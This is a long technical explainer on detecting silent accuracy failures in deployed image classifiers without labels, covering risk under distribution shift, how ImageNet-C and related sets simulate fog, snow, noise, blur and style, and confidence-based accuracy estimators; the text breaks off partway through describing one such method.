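# Monitoring deployed vision models for silent failures under simulated weather, noise, blur and style changes

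## What a monitor without labels has to detect

A vision model takes an image and predicts something about it, such as the class of an object or the presence of a tumour. Before deployment, developers measure the model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right, on images that people have labelled with the right answer. After deployment, the images can change because of fog, snow on the lens, noise from an ageing sensor, camera shake or an unfamiliar visual style. Accuracy can then fall a long way with no error message or other visible sign, which is called a silent failure. A monitor is a second program that checks the deployed model for silent failures and raises an alarm when it detects one. It usually has to work without labels, because labelling new images is slow and expensive.

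Newer models still lose accuracy in fog and snow. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tested 23 video models on clean and corrupted footage. Fog cut average accuracy on driving questions from 72.3% to 63.6%, and snow cut it from 70.9% to 61.4%. All 23 models lost at least five points in fog.

### A wrong answer that looks normal

Suppose a roadside camera photographs a bus in thick fog, and the classifier returns "van" with a probability of 0.93. The server stays up and the answer arrives as fast as ever, because the network performs the same arithmetic on a foggy image as on a clear one. The probability doesn't reveal the error either. The classifier computes it with the softmax function, which converts the scores for the known classes into positive numbers that add up to one. A high value therefore means only that "van" scored well above the other classes, which can happen even when fog obscures the bus.

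Confident errors of this kind also occur on real roads, and not only in fog. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a trial of road-sign recognition on in-vehicle hardware in which the classifier labelled a decorative blue board as a direction sign with 89% confidence. The system's filters for bad detections acted only on small or low-confidence ones, so they missed this error.

Averaging a model's confidence over many images does not necessarily reveal that it is failing. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to up to 1,000 photographs and asked five vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, to pick the object inside a red box from four options. For one of them, InternVL3.5-2B, accuracy fell from 0.98 on clear images to 0.24 at a visibility of about two metres, which is no better than guessing. The average confidence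 it stated in words rose from 0.90 to 0.93, so an operator watching that number would have seen a slight improvement. Its internal probabilities fell from 0.98 to 0.68 on average, far less than its accuracy. All five models are small and the fog is synthetic, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in larger systems.

*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) measures the share of wrong answers that a model gives with high confidence. It treats a rise in this share under corruption as a sign that the model fails silently rather than detectably.

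### Risk and harmful shift

Some notation makes the task exact. Let f be the model, X an image and Y its correct label. A loss ℓ(f(X), Y) puts a number on each mistake; the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk is the expected loss:

R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

With the simple loss, risk is one minus accuracy. An operator who minds a missed pedestrian more than a false sighting can choose a loss that penalizes misses more heavily. Source data are labelled images from the conditions under which the model was fit for approval. R(source) is the risk on these data, and R(new) is the risk on the images that arrive later.

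The joint distribution of images and labels splits into P(X), the distribution of incoming images, and P(Y | X), the distribution of correct labels for a given image. Fog changes P(X), because grey, low-contrast images become common. If the operator decides that minibuses now count as buses, P(Y | X) changes while the images stay the same.

Neither kind of change necessarily reduces accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should depend on a rise in risk, not just the presence of a shift. In one of their examples, the two classes form round clouds of points whose centres lie four standard deviations apart, and the share of one class drops from 70% to 30%. A boundary halfway between the clouds misclassifies about 2.3% of each class, so the error rate does not change. Similarly, in the fog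 experiment, SmolVLM2 answered 88% of the questions correctly at a visibility of 125 metres, compared with 85% on clear images.

The formal task is then as follows. Given a fixed model, labelled source data and new images without labels, raise an alarm when

R(new) > R(source) + ε

where ε is the tolerance, the loss of accuracy that the operator will accept. A shift that crosses this line is harmful, and any other shift is harmless. InternVL3.5-2B has a risk of 0.02 on clear images, so a tolerance of 0.05 puts the line at 0.07. Fog with 62.5 metres of visibility gives a risk of 0.05 and is harmless. Fog with 31 metres gives 0.11 and is harmful, though an operator with a tolerance of 0.10 would let it pass. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a proportional tolerance, R(new) > (1 + ε) R(source), or a fixed floor, such as an alarm whenever accuracy drops below 80%.

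### Why the images alone cannot settle it

In a greatly simplified version of the roadside camera example, every vehicle in haze shows up as either a long or a short outline, and the model calls the long ones buses and the short ones vans. Half the vehicles in the source data are buses, and 90% of the buses and 40% of the vans look long. The model therefore misclassifies 10% of the buses and 40% of the vans, for a risk of 0.25. Some weeks later, the share of long outlines has risen from 65% to 80%. The monitor has no other information, and at least two explanations fit.

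| | Long outlines | Buses | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 65% | 50% | 0.25 |
| World A: more buses on the road; buses and vans look as they did | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| World B: more long outlines; each outline means what it did | 80% | 58% | 0.275 |

With a tolerance of 0.02, the line is at 0.27. The operator wants an alarm in world B but not in world A, where the model has improved. The images follow the same distribution in both worlds, so any monitor that uses only images is as likely to raise a false alarm in A as it is to detect the failure in B.

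Statisticians call world A label shift and world B covariate shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same pair of shifts to make this point and proves a general version. Suppose the source data and the new images are consistent with two labellings that disagree about how likely some images are to belong to class 1. A model could answer 0 wherever labelling A makes class 1 more likely than labelling B does, and 1 wherever A makes it less likely. On every disputed image, this model is wrong more often under A than under B. Its risk therefore differs between the two labellings, although everything observable is the same. So nobody can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary model unless their assumptions rule out all but one labelling.

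The proof uses a model constructed for the purpose, and a particular real model may be less vulnerable, but the bus camera example involved nothing unusual. Collecting more unlabelled images does not help either, because they improve the estimate of P(X) but cannot reveal which labelling produced them. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds the same limit in the related problem of predicting a set of plausible labels.

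An operator who assumes covariate shift can estimate the new risk by reweighting the source data. Each source image's weight is the new frequency of its kind divided by the old frequency, which is 0.80/0.65 = 1.23 for long outlines and 0.20/0.35 = 0.57 for short ones. In the source data, vans with long outlines make up 20% of all vehicles and buses with short outlines 5%, so the estimate is 1.23 × 0.20 + 0.57 × 0.05, or about 0.275. This is right for world B and badly wrong for world A. Garg and colleagues note that the method also needs every kind of new image to occur in the source data. It cannot account for fog, for example, if the source data contain no foggy images.

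Simulated corruptions avoid much of this trouble. When software adds fog to a photograph of a bus, the right answer is still "bus". *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that benchmarks built this way alter the image and keep the task fixed. Developers can therefore corrupt their own labelled images, run the model and count the errors. If c stands for the corruption, the new risk is E[ℓ(f(c(X)), Y)] over the source data. The monitor still has to identify which corruption has arrived and how severe it is, and unlabelled images carry evidence about that.

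Real weather can change the mix of classes as well as the pixels. Fog, for example, may keep cyclists at home. Simulated weather leaves the scene unchanged, so the correct label stays the same, but the image may no longer contain enough information to recover it. In the thickest fog that Fauzan and Surya simulated, the models did about as well as on a blank grey picture.

### One image, a batch or a stream

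Monitors differ in how much data they use for each decision. A single-image monitor assesses whether an individual answer can be trusted. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, define silent failure at this level, as a wrong answer with a high confidence score. They compared nine confidence scores on four biomedical tasks, under shifts that included added blur, noise, distortion and brightness changes. None of the scores reliably prevented silent failures. On cell-microscopy images, they discarded the least confident answers step by step and averaged the error rate of the remaining answers over the steps. With the ordinary softmax score, that average rose from 13.3% on unshifted images to 55.6% on corrupted ones.

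Results were similar for the foggy photographs. On the murkier fog and underwater images, the three models that Fauzan and Surya examined in this way were right only 45% to 50% of the time when their internal confidence was at least 0.9. Yet some systems have time to look at only a few frames. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reviewed in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the driver-assistance system missed the impaired visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

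A batch monitor collects a set of images, perhaps 50, and decides whether accuracy over the whole set has fallen too far. It cannot identify which answers are wrong, but averaging over the set removes some of the noise in individual signals. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tested a batch monitor on CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected version of a standard set of small photographs. Classifiers do worse on this version than on the original, and the monitor raised the alarm 40% of the time with batches of 10 images and 74% with batches of 50. Larger batches take longer to fill.

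A stream monitor decides repeatedly as images arrive, and repeating a batch test makes false alarms accumulate. If each daily test has a 5% false alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) therefore aim to keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level α.

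Because conditions can drift, they compare the tolerance with the running risk, which is the average risk over all images so far. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines the task the same way and adds a short detection delay as a goal. Averaging itself causes some delay. Suppose InternVL3.5-2B has handled 1,000 clear images at a risk of 0.02 when fog raises the risk to 0.33. The running risk passes 0.07 only after 193 foggy images, even if the monitor uses the exact risks.

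Podkopaev and Ramdas control false alarms with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every moment of a stream, but their method needs labels, even if they arrive late. Amoukou and colleagues replace the labels with a second model that predicts where the first will err. Their guarantee assumes that correct answers wrongly flagged by the second model do not become more common than they were in the source data. Fog could break this assumption, for instance if the second model flags every grey image, including those the first model still gets right.

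### The parts of a monitor, and two meanings of "calibration"

To build a monitor for simulated corruptions, developers first create a corruption set by applying many corruptions at many severities to copies of labelled images, so that they know the model's accuracy under each. They then need a signal, which is a number they can compute without labels and expect to change with accuracy. A threshold on the signal determines when to raise an alarm. Finally, they need a rule for making decisions over time, which specifies how many images to pool and how to handle repeated checks.

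The results for Qwen3-VL-2B, another model in the fog study, provide a worked example, with average internal confidence as the signal and a tolerance of 0.05.

| Visibility in fog | Accuracy | Average internal confidence | Alarm wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 0.99 | 1.00 | No |
| 62.5 m | 0.97 | 0.99 | No |
| 31 m | 0.92 | 0.97 | Yes |
| 16 m | 0.74 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 8 m | 0.38 | 0.82 | Yes |

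Average confidence is a very poor estimate of accuracy, and at 8 metres it is 44 points too high. It is still usable as an alarm, since a threshold of 0.98 sorts all five rows correctly. The margin is thin, however, and a harmless change that lowered average confidence by two or three points would set off the alarm.

The word "calibration" is used for two properties. Confidence calibration means that a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Qwen3-VL-2B loses this calibration in fog. Threshold calibration means setting the alarm threshold from data to meet a chosen error rate. For example, Nguyen and colleagues compute their signal on many batches of source images and raise an alarm when a new batch reaches the top 10% of those values, which gives a false alarm rate of about 10% as long as nothing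 has changed.

Bungert and colleagues stress that good confidence calibration does not guarantee a good single-image monitor. A classifier that reports 0.75 confidence for every image and is right on 75% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which images it got wrong.

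## How fog, snow, noise, blur and style are simulated

Most corruption sets follow the pattern of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote 15 functions that each damage an image in one way, at five levels of severity, and applied them to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The 75 combinations of function and severity produce 3.75 million images with known labels.

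| Category | Main corruptions | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Developers can tune their methods on the four extra corruptions, so the main 15 stay unseen until the final test. Hendrycks and Dietterich also released versions for smaller images. One of these, CIFAR-10-C, contains corrupted copies of the test images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel-wide photographs in ten classes.

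To score a classifier, they measure E(s, c), its error rate on corruption c at severity s. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so they divide by the errors of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A low mCE does not necessarily mean that a model withstands corruption well. In an invented example, a classifier has an error rate of 0.24 on clean images and rates of 0.32, 0.42, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.81 at the five severities of some corruption. AlexNet has 0.44 on clean images and then 0.54, 0.64, 0.75, 0.86 and 0.91. The classifier's corruption error is 2.80/3.70, or 76%. Subtracting each model's clean error at every severity changes the ratio to 1.60/1.50, or 107%, so the classifier lost more accuracy than AlexNet did. Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the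 same for the widely used network ResNet-50, which had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE, which subtracts clean error in this way, of 105.0%.

The individual error rates matter more for monitoring than either average because they determine when the monitor should raise an alarm. With a tolerance of 0.10, the invented classifier's loss of 0.08 at severity 1 is harmless and its losses at the other four severities are harmful. Lowering the tolerance to 0.05 makes all five losses harmful, so this corruption can no longer be used to test for false alarms.

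### Noise and blur

The exact recipes are in the code. The settings below come from an adapted copy in YAMLE, a machine-learning library, and are for ImageNet-sized images. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

Gaussian noise imitates the noise in photos taken in low light. The software adds a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero to every colour value, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. The standard deviation rises from 0.08 at severity 1 to 0.38 at severity 5.

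Shot noise occurs because light arrives in discrete particles. The software multiplies each value by a constant, draws a random count from a Poisson distribution with that mean, and divides the count by the constant. At severity 1 the constant is 60, so a mid-grey value of 0.5 has an expected count of 30. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, here 5.5, or 0.09 after the division. At severity 5 the constant is 3, the expected count is 1.5, and the standard deviation after the division is 0.41. Unlike Gaussian noise, shot noise is smaller in absolute terms for darker values.

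Impulse noise, which bit errors can cause, sets randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 1. It affects 3% of the values at severity 1 and 27% at severity 5.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. For defocus blur, the weights form a disc, because an out-of-focus lens spreads a point of light into a disc. The disc's radius grows from 3 pixels at severity 1 to 10 at severity 5, so the number of pixels averaged grows from about 29 to about 317. For motion blur, the weights lie along a line at a random angle and fade towards both ends. YAMLE rewrote the motion blur function to avoid a dependency, so its output may not match the original function's exactly.

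Severity is a relative scale, so the same level can mean different amounts of corruption on different image sets. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, Gaussian noise at severity 5 has a standard deviation of 0.10, which is weaker than severity 2 on ImageNet-sized images. An alarm threshold reported to work up to severity 3 may therefore tolerate quite different amounts of corruption depending on the image set.

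### Snow and fog

YAMLE's snow function has five steps:

1. Draw a random number for every pixel from a normal distribution.
2. Enlarge this layer, so that single pixels become flakes.
3. Set every value below a cutoff to zero, which leaves scattered flakes.
4. Smear the flakes with motion blur at a random slant, so that they seem to fall.
5. Blend the photograph with a brighter, greyer version of itself, then add the flakes and a second copy of them turned upside down.

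The share of the greyer version rises from 20% to 45%.

Fog starts from a random cloud pattern, which the software builds with the diamond-square algorithm. It sets the centre of each square in a grid to the average of the corners plus a random offset, fills in the midpoints of the sides in a similar way, and repeats on a grid half as coarse with smaller offsets. This produces large soft patches with finer detail inside them. If F is the cloud pattern, J the clear image, c the fog strength and 1 the brightest value in the image, the result is

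I = (J + cF) / (1 + c)

With t = 1/(1 + c), this is the same as I = Jt + F(1 − t). The strength c rises from 1.5 to 3, so t falls from 0.40 to 0.25. At severity 1, every part of the scene keeps 40% of its contrast, regardless of its distance from the camera.

### Fog that thickens with distance

Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The standard optical model for daytime fog is

I = Jt + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

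where A is the brightness of the fog itself, d is the distance to the object in metres, and β is the density of the fog. The factor t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used this model to make Foggy Cityscapes, which adds fog to 20,550 street scenes photographed in clear weather. They define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 0.05, which is 2.996/β. Fog by definition means a visibility below one kilometre, so β is at least 0.003.

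Suppose β is 0.03, for a visibility of 100 metres, and A is 0.9. A pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 0.2, and the wall behind the pedestrian has a brightness of 0.6. The comparison is ImageNet-C fog at severity 1, at a point where the cloud pattern is 0.5.

| Method | Distance | t | Coat | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | Any | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Distance-based fog | 10 m | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
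| Distance-based fog | 100 m | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet-C fog | 10 m | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet-C fog | 100 m | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

At 10 metres the coat has the same brightness under both methods. At 100 metres the distance-based fog almost erases the pedestrian, while the overlay leaves 40% of the contrast. The difference may have little effect on a classifier whose images usually show one large object. It matters a great deal for a road camera, because distance-based fog hides far pedestrians first, while the overlay reduces contrast across the whole image at once. A monitor tuned on the overlay may come to rely on uniform greyness and miss fog that has so far hidden only the end of the street.

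The physical model needs a distance for every pixel, but Cityscapes only has estimates from a pair of cameras, and these have errors and large gaps. Sakaridis and colleagues divide each image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour, treat each patch as a flat surface, and fit a plane to the patches that have enough reliable measurements. They give each remaining patch the plane of a reliable patch that is close in colour and position. They then compute t from the completed distances and smooth it, using the colour image to locate the edges.

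Simulated fog still has some errors. According to *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019), colour textures leaked into the fog of Foggy Cityscapes, so a pattern on a flat wall could change the fog in front of it. A later version reduces this by using labelled object boundaries. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids the problem by adding fog to computer-generated streets, where the distances are exact. According to the same paper, driving datasets usually give depth measured straight ahead from the image plane, which is shorter than the distance light travels from objects at the side. For an object 30 degrees off centre, the true distance is 15% longer. Even with exact distances, the fog model does not suit fog banks or headlights at night, because it assumes uniform fog and even lighting.

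### Changing the style

A style change alters texture and colour over the whole image, and no simple formula on pixels produces it. Stylisation software works on the internal features of a neural network instead. The network turns an image into many feature maps, each of which records how strongly some pattern, such as a diagonal stroke, appears at each place. The mean and standard deviation of a map show how much of the pattern the image contains and how unevenly, but not where it is. Style transfer by matching feature statistics keeps the places from the photograph and takes the mean and standard deviation from a painting:

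z′ = σ(painting) × (z − μ(photo)) / σ(photo) + μ(painting)

Here z is the value at one position in a feature map. If the map has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in the photograph, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 in the painting, a value of 3 in the photograph becomes 8, which is still one standard deviation above the mean. A second network turns the adjusted maps back into an image.

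Geirhos and colleagues used this technique in 2019 to make Stylized-ImageNet, in which each ImageNet photograph takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting. A cat keeps its outline but may have brush strokes in place of fur. They designed the set to train classifiers to rely less on texture. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that training a ResNet-50 on ordinary and stylised images together lowered its mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%. The stylised copies are useful for monitoring because each has a clean counterpart with the same label. Developers can also vary the severity by mixing the original and adjusted features in different proportions.

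Some style test sets are collected rather than simulated. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. Their style changes are real, but the pictures have no matching photographs. A sketch of one dog differs from a photograph of another in pose, background and framing as well as style, and artists may favor some breeds over others. This makes it hard to tell how much of a drop in accuracy is due to style. Collected sets are therefore better for a final test than for working out which change a monitoring signal responds to.

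### Later sets, and models that have seen the old corruptions

As ImageNet-C became the standard test, developers found training methods that raised scores on it. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie showed in 2021 that some of these methods worked largely because their training distortions resembled the test corruptions. They built ImageNet-C-bar from corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C. 3D Common Corruptions, from 2022, adds the scene geometry that ImageNet-C lacks, using depth maps to make fog that thickens with distance, blur that depends on where the lens focuses, and motion blur that smears near objects more than far ones.

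Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection in *LAION-C* that models now train on hundreds of millions of web images, many of which are already blurry, noisy, foggy or heavily compressed. A model that does well on ImageNet-C may therefore have seen the corruptions in training rather than learned to cope with unfamiliar images.

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence suggesting that models trained on web data have already seen corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. They easily found similar pictures in LAION-400M, a large web dataset, by searching for the names of the corruptions. The statistical distance between image features was about 40 for LAION and ImageNet-C, compared with about 70 for LAION and their own image set. Scores on ImageNet-C had also levelled off at a high value, while scores on the new set still varied widely. This makes prior exposure likely,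 but it doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high score could also reflect real robustness.

LAION-C, a new image set, uses six distortions that are rare even on the web. They rebuild the image as a mosaic of other pictures, draw it in bent vertical lines, shift strips of it sideways, cover it with geometric shapes or small picture stickers, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. The set has 16 broad classes and over 130,000 images. A large vision transformer pretrained on web images got 99.8% right on clean images from these classes and 57.3% on LAION-C. The best of the 19 people tested got 55.2%, and GPT-4o got 54.1%. After further training on the distortions, the same transformer averaged about 88%, which shows that the images still contain usable information.

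Roadside cameras are unlikely to produce mosaics, so LAION-C is a poor guide to performance in ordinary operating conditions. It is more useful for testing how a monitor performs on shifts its developers didn't anticipate. The web-training argument also affects which alarms count as false. If a model has learned to handle mild fog, an alarm triggered by mild fog alone is a false alarm for that model, however different the images look.

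### How much accuracy recent models lose

Familiar corruptions still harm models that have been exposed to web images. *GRAPE-Bench* tested 23 open video models, several from 2025 and 2026, and their losses varied widely with the type of corruption. The first four rows below cover driving scenes, and the rest cover daily life.

| Corruption | Mean loss (points) | Range over the 23 models |
|---|---|---|
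| Snow | 9.5 | 6.4 to 11.9 |
| Rain | 8.9 | 6.1 to 12.0 |
| Fog | 8.7 | 5.0 to 12.6 |
| Night | 6.4 | 4.5 to 9.4 |
| Obscured glass | 20.1 | 15.3 to 24.2 |
| Defocus blur | 14.1 | 10.8 to 19.4 |
| Motion blur | 7.1 | 4.5 to 9.9 |
| Bit errors | 4.4 | 2.9 to 6.4 |

Each corruption has a single fixed strength and its own source videos, so these numbers don't show that snow is worse than fog. A slightly thicker fog setting could reverse the order. The individual losses are more reliable than their ranking, because each compares answers to the same questions about the same scenes.

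Larger models often do better, but not consistently. In the Qwen3.5 family, the loss over all twelve corruptions was 10.4 points for the smallest model, 11.3 for the next size up and 7.9 for the largest. Accuracy also fell more on easy questions than on hard ones. Snow lowered it by 13.9 points on basic questions about the scene and by 6.7 on the hardest, perhaps partly because accuracy on the hard questions was lower to begin with. An average over all questions can therefore understate the loss on the simple judgments that matter for braking.

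Whether footage is harmful depends on the model, so developers have to measure the losses for each model they monitor. With a tolerance of five points, simulated night is harmless for Ovis2.5-9B, which loses 4.5 points, but harmful for Qwen3-VL-4B, which loses 9.4.

The rendering is more careful than ImageNet-C's in some ways. It draws rain and snow as several layers of particles that move consistently from frame to frame, and it adds haze and changes in lighting. But the software doesn't reconstruct the geometry of the scene, and its fog is a drifting translucent layer with reduced contrast. A later section covers how well such results carry over to real weather.

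### What a set for monitoring needs

ImageNet-C was built to compare classifiers, so it makes sense for it to include plenty of damaging corruption. A test set for monitors also needs images that look different but cause no harmful loss of accuracy, to measure the false alarm rate under harmless shifts. Lohn (2020) argues in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that accuracy falls gradually as images move away from the training conditions. If so, the mildest levels of each corruption should include harmless cases, provided the steps between levels are small enough.

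Results for the large transformer in the LAION-C tests show why five standard levels may not be enough. On the checkerboard distortion, its accuracy was 99.7%, 98.4%, 95.1%, 90.7% and 56.6% at the five levels, compared with 99.8% on clean images. With a tolerance of five points, the first two levels are clearly harmless. The loss at the third is 4.7 points, with a sampling error of about 0.3 points on 4,368 images, so the true loss could be above or below the tolerance. On the mosaic distortion, accuracy was only 89.0% at level 1, so no level was harmless.

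Developers can solve this by choosing corruption strengths for each model. Most corruption functions accept any strength, so developers can start with one harmless and one harmful setting, test the midpoint, and keep halving the interval until they find where the loss crosses the tolerance. They can then add several strengths on each side of that point and report the borderline ones separately.

Simulations also need to combine corruptions. Images from a camera in evening fog can have low contrast, sensor noise and compression artifacts all at once, while ImageNet-C applies one main corruption at a time. The accuracy loss from a combination may differ from the sum of the separate losses. For example, if fog leaves 40% of the contrast, the same sensor noise is 2.5 times as large relative to the object's remaining contrast. The order also matters, so the simulation should apply weather first,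 then lens blur, sensor noise and compression, as happens in a real camera. Fifteen corruptions at five severities already give 2,625 pairs of different types, so it is more practical to sample the combinations that are likely to occur in deployment.

*Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) describes software that lets users choose and mix distortions. The software searches for the parts of an image where a distortion is most likely to make the classifier fail, so the results are useful for a stress test but would overstate how often ordinary noise causes errors.

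A test set for a stream monitor also needs corruptions that begin gradually. Hendrycks and Dietterich made a companion set, ImageNet-P, with sequences of more than 30 frames. In most of them, each frame slightly alters the one before, for example by adding a little snow or tilting the view. The sequences are deliberately mild because they measure whether a classifier keeps changing its answer. Testing a monitor also requires sequences in which the corruption grows severe enough to harm the model's performance.

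Suppose the fog density β rises evenly over 1,000 frames, reducing visibility from 1,000 metres to 50. If tests on labelled images show that the model's loss exceeds the tolerance once visibility falls to 150 metres, the harmful shift begins at about frame 300. A monitor that raises an alarm at frame 420 has a detection delay of 120 frames. An alarm at frame 200 would be false, even though the fog was already visible. The cloud pattern should drift smoothly during the ramp, because a new random pattern in every frame would cause flicker, which the monitor might detect instead of the fog.

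Developers should keep some corruption types back for testing. This matters most for monitors that learn from corrupted images, because they can learn to recognise patterns specific to the software instead of the damage it simulates. YAMLE's frost, for example, comes from only five pictures of ice. Holding back speckle noise after tuning on Gaussian noise is a weak test because the two look alike, and the results of Mintun and colleagues suggest that such similarity can inflate scores. It is safer to hold back a whole category, such as every kind of blur, together with a few distortions as strange as those in LAION-C. The training and test images also need to come from different source photographs. When *GRAPE-Bench* used its corrupted videos for training, it split them by source video so that no scene appeared in both the training and test data.

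## Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

The easiest signal for a monitor to obtain is the classifier's confidence, because the classifier outputs it with every prediction. If the classifier's average confidence on 1,000 images is 0.87, the simplest monitor estimates that 87% of the predictions are correct.

### Calibration error and temperature

The raw class scores that go into the softmax function are called logits. The probability of class j is

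pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ)

where z stands for the logits, and the confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for bus, van and lorry become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the answer is "bus" with a confidence of 0.84.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts images into bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and compares confidence with accuracy inside each bin:

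ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of images in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model classifies 60 of 100 images with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80% of them right, and classifies the other 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 75% right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12.

Temperature scaling is the standard way to correct miscalibrated confidence. It divides every logit by a single temperature T before the softmax. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in the bus from 0.84 to 0.63, and a temperature below 1 raises it. Developers choose the T that maximizes the overall probability of the correct labels on held-out source images. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same.

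If the model's confidence is calibrated on the new images, its average over those images equals the accuracy. But developers can only check calibration on the source data. If confidence is miscalibrated, its average matches the accuracy only when overconfidence on some images cancels underconfidence on others. This happens in the example above, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.78 despite an ECE of 0.12, but the two would differ with a different mix of easy and hard images.

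### What corruption does to calibration

Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that temperature scaling works well on images like the source data but often fails even under moderate shift. Later work has mostly confirmed this for larger models.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features, on satellite and aerial photographs. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features. Average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 under simulated cloud at severity 3 and 0.15 at severity 5. Motion blur reduced it less, to 0.47 at severity 5. Almost every model became more overconfident as severity rose. At the worst cloud level, the models' calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, compared with an average of less than 0.04 on clean images.

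Temperature scaling barely changed the average ECE of the encoders trained on satellite or aerial images at cloud severity 3, which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Averaging five separately trained classifiers helped somewhat at that severity. A Gaussian-process classifier, which has uncertainty built into it, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clean images. A developer could not have used calibration on clean images to pick the best-calibrated encoder for cloudy ones, because the two rankings were almost unrelated.

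Corruption can improve calibration in heavily pretrained models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six classifiers on ImageNet-C. ECE rose with severity in the three older models, as expected, but fell in the three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. The newer models are underconfident on clean images, where ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094. Corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, but in the newer models this first offsets the underconfidence, which lowers ECE.

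That also explains why temperature scaling can make calibration worse. On clean images, it cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But it corrects underconfidence by raising every confidence, and under severe corruption the raised values exceed the model's accuracy. For EVA, scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5.

The newer models' good calibration probably comes more from their training data than from their design. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions, calibration error again rose along with classification error. A team that adapts a large pretrained model to its own cameras should therefore expect overconfidence until tests on its own corruption set show otherwise.

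### Subtracting the gap that is already known

Difference of Confidences, or DoC, uses only the change in confidence. It takes the accuracy on source data and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

estimated accuracy = A(source) − [C(source) − C(new)]

where A is accuracy and C is average confidence. This removes any constant gap between the two. For Qwen3-VL-2B in fog with 8 metres of visibility, the figures given earlier lead to an estimate of 0.99 − (1.00 − 0.82) = 0.81. The true accuracy was 0.38, so DoC is 43 points too high and barely improves on the raw average of 0.82. Its assumption is that confidence and accuracy fall by the same amount, and here accuracy fell by 61 points while confidence fell by 18.

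DoC can also give a wrong estimate when ECE improves. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 0.86 and an average confidence of 0.77 on source data. In fog both drop to 0.60, so average confidence now matches accuracy. DoC subtracts the 17-point fall in confidence from 0.86 and gives an estimate of 0.69, nine points too high.

### Counting the answers above a cut-off

Average Thresholded Confidence, or ATC, is the method that Garg and colleagues proposed in the same work as their impossibility proof. It doesn't read confidence as a probability at all. It needs only a score that tends to be higher for right answers, and works as follows:

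1. Run the model on labelled source images and measure its error rate.
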